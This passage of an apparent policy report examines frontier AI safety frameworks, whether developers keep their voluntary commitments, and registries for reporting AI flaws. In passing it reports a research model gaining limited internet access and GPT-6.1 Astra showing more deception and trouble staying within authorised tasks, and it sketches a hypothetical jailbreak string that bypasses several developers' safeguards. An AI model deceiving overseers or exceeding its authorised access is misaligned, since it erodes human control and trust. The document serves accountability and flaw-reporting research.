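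The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three policies addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. The companies also planned to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, limit misuse after release, and halt release or development if safeguards fell short. They intended their tests to draw out everything a model could do, and to run them during training as well as before and after release. The language on accountability was weaker, and METR found intentions to "explore" mechanisms such as outside or board oversight.

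Companies' frameworks share these elements, but the number they share is a poor measure of how strict the frameworks are. Two frameworks can both include a threshold for biological weapons but set it at very different levels.

### Principles, standards and safety cases

A list of principles has no thresholds. A principle such as "develop AI responsibly" applies equally to every model, so no test result can trigger it. Google, for example, publishes AI Principles to guide its work in general, alongside its Frontier Safety Framework.

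A technical standard comes from an outside body and is open to any organisation. ISO 42001, for example, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can obtain a certificate of compliance without deciding how much biological knowledge is too much for a model. Developers still borrow from standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, among its influences.

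A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Developers can use one to show that a system satisfies their safety framework. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before the company can release a model broadly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

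Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A critic can dispute one claim and see which other parts of the argument depend on it.

Anthropic has changed the "then" half of its commitments. Earlier versions of its policy attached lists of controls to future capability levels, but the company came to find such lists too rigid. For future levels it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. This approach suits a field in which the best safeguard may change within months, but it is harder to enforce. Competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas anyone can check whether a company has installed a listed control. Anthropic recognises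 the difficulty and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### Two borderline texts

IBM has summarised how it already governs AI. The summary may describe good practice, but it falls outside the definition used here because it sets no thresholds for severe risks at which IBM would act, so no test result could show that IBM had broken it.

An exception for competitors makes it harder to say what a framework commits a developer to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it change its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has arisen, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase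 the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This still counts as a framework because the thresholds remain and outsiders can see whether OpenAI announced an exception, but the commitment has changed. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at eight on a ten-point scale and a rival released a similar model with safeguards at two, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to three. Only its own judgement about overall risk would keep it higher. The least careful company in the market could lower the minimum for every company with such a clause. Without the conditions, though, the safeguards would be little more than a statement of intent.

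Anthropic promises stricter conduct in two competitive situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards before going ahead. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In that case, it keeps its basic protections and would "strongly consider" a pause.

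### What developers use frameworks for

A framework helps safety staff compete for people and computing power within a company. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it as a past success of its policy. A dated public goal gives several departments a reason to do work that may conflict with the next product launch. Anthropic now has a Frontier Safety Roadmap for this purpose. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets "against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments.

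Frameworks also offer assurance to governments and customers, most of whom cannot test a frontier model themselves, though how much assurance depends on who checks the developer's work. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits from its public version information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish what they like, including criticism, except for confidential details.

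Frameworks have also served as prototypes for law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Law now influences what companies publish in turn, and they have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and uses "catastrophic risk" in its voluntary policy without adopting any legal definition.

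Separate documents make it easier to see what the law requires. They may also let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the text a regulator enforces. Voluntary frameworks remain easy to change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change, but the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Some revisions have removed earlier promises, including the original commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready.

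### Limits that developers would share

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed extending the if-then form from single companies to the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that each developer adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold.

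Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually appears in a text of N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. A perplexity threshold would reflect improvements in algorithms, which the training-compute thresholds in EU and Californian law do not. Developers would need to agree on a test text and a unit, because the result depends on both.

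Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability. Loss is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

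Under the proposal, a limit moves only after a developer has demonstrated safeguards. That is still a limit, so Downes (2026) is too harsh in *People must remain in control of the future* when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But the two principles contain no figure for the first threshold and do not specify who would judge the demonstration, so they lack parts that even a weak company framework has.

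On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause by one company does not solve the collective action problem. A common limit would address it and remove the main reason for exceptions about rivals, if each developer could tell whether the others were complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a start by publishing their loss curves, though these are self-reported by the companies that the limit would bind.

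## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

Whether a developer keeps its commitments depends on how much it promised in writing, whether outsiders can find evidence that it delivered, and whether it still delivered when that meant losing time or money. A developer can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, it might comply perfectly with a vague framework, or have excellent security but publish nothing about it.

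### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who governs the process.

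Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Full marks would require the kind of assurance expected of a nuclear operator, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 on audits and 10 on thresholds, and another the reverse, each would average 45 but the ceiling would be 80. The actual ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could promise much more by adopting practices their peers already use.

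Governance had the highest ceiling, at 75 per cent, but a median of only 20. Immature science is a poor excuse for the low scores, because other industries have long appointed risk officers and run internal audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Risk analysis had the lowest ceiling, at 39 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

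Many of the promises are also hard to break. For example, a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account. Their scores measure what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that.

### What outsiders can verify

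*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the commitments that seven companies made in July 2023, eight more made that September, and Apple made in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. It excludes leaks and press reports, so each company could control its score by choosing what to publish.

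The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were weakest on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. This commitment has three indicators, giving 48 scores across the sixteen companies. If the indicators count equally, the researchers found evidence in only eight of the 48 cases, all from the other five companies.

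One of the three indicators is a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to copy a model. A company gets 1 if it has published enough to show that it runs such a programme and 0 otherwise. A company that runs an excellent programme but keeps it secret also gets 0.

A company that has published nothing about a commitment has not necessarily broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a detailed description of insider detection could help an insider evade it. Some companies may also have given the information to a government in confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, but reply that the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency, and that most could reveal something without weakening security. A company could, for example, confirm that a programme exists without explaining how it works.

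The reply is a good argument for publishing more, but a zero still does not prove that a company broke its commitment. Some zeros may not even indicate a security gap, since several signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights of their own to protect. A 1 also does not show that the commitment changed anything, because the company might have run the programme anyway.

Sometimes only the developer can report a lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The admission is still in the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the risk minimal and responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

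### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The French developer Mistral came last with 0.33. Anthropic received a B- for safety frameworks, but no company scored above a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

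The overall grade is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because it averages promises, conduct and benchmark results. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no published framework but received some credit in that area for signing commitments. The experts also chose their own weights within each area, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

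Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objects that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This objection may explain a low mark for safeguards but not the absence of a framework.

The Future of Life Institute's individual findings are more useful than its grades. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI had also told the institute that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used within the company. Testing before public release can still come too late if the danger arises inside the developer's own network.

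### What Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote

Anthropic wrote in its first policy, in 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments.

Anthropic strengthened some of its commitments in 2025 and weakened others. In March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In May, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects models against theft. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but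 the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The Risk Reports, the roadmap and the outside reviews also date from this version. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

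- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies.

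Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but that openly withdrawing a promise shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not restore the obligation to do so.

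In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributes the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI justified it by saying that a rival's release could change the risks its safeguards were meant to address.

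In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its framework again, this time to make its controls stricter. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the existing framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full activity and an alignment test that the model must pass before staff can use it. The test partly closes the gap in internal testing that the index had identified two months earlier.

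### When keeping a promise was expensive

The table compares six cases in which a commitment or a safety concern had a price, even if a small one.

| Case | What the developer did | What its written promise required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, which OpenAI only suspected at the time |
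| OpenAI, September 2026 | Stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | Safeguards during development for models at the Critical level |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No threshold for deception in the 2025 framework |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Paused general release of new advanced models | Only to "strongly consider" a pause in a close race with a careless rival |
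| Anthropic, 2024 | Finished evaluations three days late | Evaluations every three months |
| Z.ai and Mistral | Had published no framework by June 2026 | Publication by February 2025, as both promised in Seoul |

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a developer. SmarterX reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

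But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face breach, which had involved another of its models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened. A company in that position has good reasons to stop and check its systems, whatever its policy requires.

The September pause also followed an incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Days later the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI cancelled a planned October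 launch, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Shelving a finished model is a sacrifice that counts in OpenAI's favour. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI keeps its commitments, because the 2025 framework sets High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities but not for dishonesty. Outsiders could not have looked up the standard OpenAI applied beforehand, so they could not have objected if it had quietly applied a lower one.

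Anthropic's pause is even stranger because the company had removed its commitment to pause nine months earlier. The pause applies to general release, so it costs Anthropic sales but does not necessarily slow its research. By early December it had lasted less than a week, which is too short to show how much revenue the company is prepared to lose.

The missing frameworks are the clearest breach in the table. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, were more than a year past the deadline for theirs. Writing a framework costs far less than stopping a training run, so expense probably doesn't explain the delay.

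These six cases cannot show how often developers choose caution, because they are not a fair sample of decisions. A company has good reason to announce a pause, but a decision to go ahead after a worrying test may never become public. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not correct this bias.

### Does competition erode promises?

One argument is that competition leads developers to weaken their voluntary commitments. Safeguards take time and computing power and reduce sales, so a rival that skips them gets ahead. No one can punish a company for amending a voluntary policy, so even a careful company eventually amends its own, and others can then cite that change to justify theirs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. Rost takes accountability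 to require a body that can see what a company does, demand reasons and impose consequences, and a company that polices its own commitments has no such body above it.

The written record supports the argument that voluntary commitments erode. Four leading developers retreated from their pledges to pause, and OpenAI's own rules now take its rivals' behaviour into account. One expert on the index panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which fits the expectation that erosion spreads from one developer to others.

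Anthropic's own explanation only partly fits. Promising a level of security that no company can reach is useless, with or without competitors. But a company can always stop training, however poor its security, so unreachable security standards do not explain why Anthropic had to drop the pause commitment. Ambiguous test results do not explain it either, because Anthropic had previously responded to ambiguity by adding safeguards as a precaution, and the same caution would favour pausing. A pause is unattractive because other companies would carry on, so the erosion argument is right on this point.

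Competition has also spread promises. Anthropic hoped in 2023 to start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies later added classifiers much like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Governments were also pressing these companies, so it is hard to know how much of this was imitation, but a simple race to the bottom would not have produced it.

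OpenAI's pause in August is even harder to reconcile with the idea that competition erodes voluntary commitments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a delay especially unwelcome.

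In 2026, developers weakened their promises to pause but paused more often. Competition probably affects what companies promise more than what they do after a frightening incident. A pledge binds a company in situations it cannot foresee, including when a rival is about to overtake it, whereas the company can reverse a pause in two weeks. Laws that fine developers for breaking their own frameworks could widen the gap between promises and actions by giving developers another reason to promise less.

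## What a registry is and how existing registries are organised

To check what sixteen companies had done about their White House commitments, Wang and colleagues had to search whatever each company had chosen to publish. A registry would have given them one maintained collection to search. Its common format lets readers compare entries, and its stated rule on who files what and when lets them tell whether a missing entry is overdue. If every developer must file within a month of releasing a model, a reader who finds no entry after two months knows that the developer is late.

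A registry contains what someone filed. A scorecard, such as the AI Safety Index, contains outsiders' judgements of companies, and those judges could use registry filings as evidence. A page of links points to documents that may share only a subject. A licence gives permission to do something, whereas a registry can record something without authorising it, as a register of births does. Registration comes close to licensing if the law bans unregistered products and an official can refuse to register a product that seems unsafe.

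### Six design choices

Anyone who sets up a registry has to make at least six choices.

| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry describes | A developer, model, system, test, flaw or incident | What readers can count and compare |
| Who files | Developers, outside researchers, users, public bodies or the registry's editors | How much the filer knows, and how freely they report bad news |
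| When | Before release, soon after an event, at fixed intervals or at any time | Whether anyone can tell that an entry is late |
| Who may read it | Everyone, affected developers or only a regulator | Who can check a claim, and how much sensitive detail an entry can hold |
| Who checks it | Nobody, editors, an independent panel or an authority | How long a false entry survives |
| What follows from not filing | Nothing, bad publicity, a fine or exclusion from the market | Whether those with bad news file at all |

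A registry's organisation depends most on what each entry describes. Suppose one jailbreak works on three models from two developers, and a criminal uses it once to defraud someone. A registry of developers would have two entries, a registry of models would have three, and a registry of flaws or one of incidents would each have one. None of these registries would show how often each model fails.

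None of the existing registries described here has entries for whole red-team exercises. Red-teamers file reports in several of them, but each report describes a single flaw and omits the hours spent, the methods used and the failed attempts. A flaw registry therefore can't show how often attacks succeed. If testers found 40 jailbreaks in 40,000 attempts on model A and 4 in 400 attempts on model B, the success rates would be 0.1 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B, but a registry that listed only the jailbreaks would make A look ten times worse.

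A public event at DEF CON in 2024 came closer. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), participants received descriptions of what a model was meant to do, submitted statistically supported reports through a dedicated platform, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The event had a common format and a serious check on entries, which most registries lack. However, it was a one-off pilot, and its entries still described flaws.

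### Twelve systems for reporting flaws

FLARE-AI is a proposed single form for reporting AI flaws. A flaw here is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a safety, security or other policy to be violated, whether or not harm has occurred. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents before designing the form.

Four of the twelve belong to AI developers and cover only their own products: Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, OpenAI's form for reporting content, and Google's bug bounty, which includes AI. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run reporting programmes for many clients. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities, and CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency. The nonprofit MITRE collects attacks on AI systems in ATLAS. Mozilla's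 0DIN is a bug bounty for AI from many developers. AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC are public collections of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a framework for incident reports.

In the table, a hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident. "Shares reports" means the operator has a process for passing reports to others or coordinating disclosure with them.

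| System | Accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Shares reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
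| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All of these | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | All of these | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD incident framework | All of these | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

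A registry is a collection of entries, and a form is only a way to submit them, so not all twelve are registries. The AI Incident Database is one because it keeps public entries in a common format, drawn from incidents that have appeared in the news. OpenAI's content form feeds an internal process, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI keeps the reports as a collection. The OECD framework has no public form, though the Netherlands and some other countries use it to share information internally.

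The "yes" for sharing in the developers' rows is also weaker than it looks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

The comparison identifies five problems: reporters cannot easily find the right channel, the systems differ in scope, their forms collect different information, reports rarely go beyond the first recipient, and few operators give guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

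### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, gets past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She wants all three companies to fix the flaw before she publishes.

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system first has to find out where to report it. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and fewer knew about CERT/CC or MITRE. At OpenAI, the researcher has to choose between two forms that can cover the same kind of flaw. Google distinguishes four types of prompt attack, but its bounty programme accepts only three, and reports about forbidden content go elsewhere.

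She then has at least 36 required fields to complete if she uses OpenAI's Bugcrowd form (4 fields), Google's form (8) and Anthropic's form (5), asks CERT/CC to coordinate the repair (13) and files a public record with AVID (6). Much of this is the same information in different words, because the organisations classify flaws and harms differently.

A report may still lack what its recipients need. To reproduce a flaw, a developer wants to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and from where. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most forms have a field for the model's name and leave the other details to free text. Recipients also consider it critical to know whether a flaw is already public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

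The researcher may well give up after one report. If she reports only to Anthropic, it can add a safeguard, but OpenAI and Google have no reason to look for the flaw until someone else finds it.

FLARE-AI would replace the five forms with a single form that opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers no, yes and no, and the program treats her report as a vulnerability. If someone had already used the string to cause harm, the program would treat it as a security incident and show different fields.

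If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the process stops. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, so the program does not accept the evidence and refers the reporter to specialised authorities.

The researcher next selects the affected models and describes the flaw. She must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. Based on her answers, the program suggests recipients, including the developers of the selected models, and she decides who receives the report. The report goes out through official email addresses or direct connections between computer systems, in a format that other databases can import. She can also download the report without sending it to anyone.

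### What a single form can and cannot fix

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the form. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and others came from incident databases, bounty platforms and government. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The form's six required fields and many optional ones are a compromise between the two. Academics pointed out that a model which flatters its users may do little harm to any one person but a great deal across a society, so the form now has separate scales for individual and societal harm.

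Red-teamers and security researchers also used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. Their difficulties led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. This is good evidence that the form is usable, but not that more people will report flaws or that developers will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave those measurements to future work. Developers can ignore reports from FLARE-AI as easily as those submitted through their own forms.

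For decades, software security has had CVE, a public catalogue that assigns each known software vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. AI flaws are harder to catalogue in this way because a jailbreak may work three times in ten, whereas a given bug is either present in a piece of software or not. Most people also use commercial models over the internet, where the developer can change the model without telling them, so a reported flaw may be impossible to reproduce a few days later.

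FLARE-AI is not a registry, because it does not store reports centrally. This is a sensible precaution, since a central store of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but it means that nobody can use FLARE-AI to count the reports a developer received or measure how long the developer took to respond. Any public record has to come from the databases to which reporters send their reports. Sending a report through FLARE-AI also does not fulfil a legal duty to report an incident, because the program does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the AI Office.

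Better reporting forms cannot remove another limitation of voluntary flaw reporting, which is that it depends on what outsiders happen to find and choose to report. Developers decide how to red-team their own models, so a registry of that testing would need them to file the reports.

### The OECD's questionnaire for developers

The closest international example is a reporting framework that the OECD opened in February 2025, separate from the OECD's incident framework. It concerns the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. The code includes testing before and after release, with red teaming as one method.

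Organisations fill in a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, protects its systems, reports publicly, governs itself, marks AI-generated content, invests in safety research and serves wider human interests. Organisations also describe how they test whether a system is fit to leave development, and the questionnaire gives red teaming as an example. Other questions cover outside experts and channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

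Twenty organisations filed in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as NTT and NEC, and some much smaller organisations.

This is a registry because it has a collection, a common format and a filing rule, but each entry describes an organisation. A company that released three models in a year could describe its testing of all three in one answer. It could properly reply, "We conduct internal and external red teaming before major releases", which would fill in hardly any of the eight fields of a red-teaming disclosure. A reader would not learn which version the testers attacked or whether the attacks succeeded.

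The OECD does not audit the answers, and organisations that do not take part face no penalty. Publishing the answers still has some value because a journalist or former employee can compare them with what the company did. Evasion is also easier to spot when companies answer the same questions in writing than when each designs its own document.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act creates a registry with legal force, but for a different part of the AI market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* requires the Commission to work with the member states to set up and maintain a database of high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

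A company that sells software for sorting CVs must register in the EU database before putting the software on the market. Bauer Group's *EU Database Registration* lists the contents of an entry, including the provider's name and contact details, the system's version and purpose, the countries where it is offered, a link to the instructions for use and a reference to the declaration that it conforms to EU law. A public authority that wants to use the software must also register and select the system from the database. Private employers may register voluntarily.

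The main part of the database must be free, searchable and machine-readable, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. The European Commission's *Article 71* notes that some sections will not be public, including entries on law enforcement, migration and border control. These uses are among the hardest for affected people to discover by themselves.

A rejected job applicant could use the database to learn that the software exists, who made it and what it is for, but not whether anyone had tested it for discrimination or what they found. The provider keeps test results in its technical documentation, which authorities, but not the public, can demand.

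Some systems in these fields are exempt from the high-risk rules because their providers judge that they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration of these systems. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that legislators kept the requirement but simplified the entries. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removes from the entry the provider's summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available.

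Deleting the reasons is a loss because readers will see which exemption a provider claims but not its argument for claiming it. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will only be able to spot suspicious entries and ask an authority to investigate.

The same law postponed the core rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, most of which this database does not cover, now apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators did not postpone the separate article containing the duty to register. Companies might therefore still have had to register by August 2026, according to a news report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*.

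In practice the registration duty probably has little effect before December 2027, because the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed rules. The article that makes registration one of a provider's finable obligations is also postponed. Once that article applies, Article 99 of the AI Act allows a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover for failing to register.

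The database will also have lawful gaps. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, and systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. For years, a job applicant who can't find an employer's software in the database won't know whether the provider broke the law or sold the system before the rules applied.

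### The list of models with systemic risk

The high-risk database covers systems for particular uses, so a general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 Astra does not belong in it merely because it is powerful. The Act provides a separate public list for the most advanced models. Under the rule, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

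The Commission learns of most such models from providers' notifications and then decides what to publish. The Act sets no deadline for the first list and does not require it to contain anything beyond the models themselves. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published an official list.

Even a list of names would be useful. A hospital that builds a service on a model could check whether the provider has a legal duty to test it adversarially, without estimating the model's training compute. Researchers could see whether a model they consider dangerous was missing and ask why. But an entry would show only that the duty exists, so a provider that had red-teamed its model for six months would have the same entry as one that had done nothing.

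### A proposal for national registries of models

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed that each national government keep a registry with more information about each model. Developers would register models before deploying them publicly. The threshold would exclude models already on the market in September 2024 but include the next generation of frontier models.

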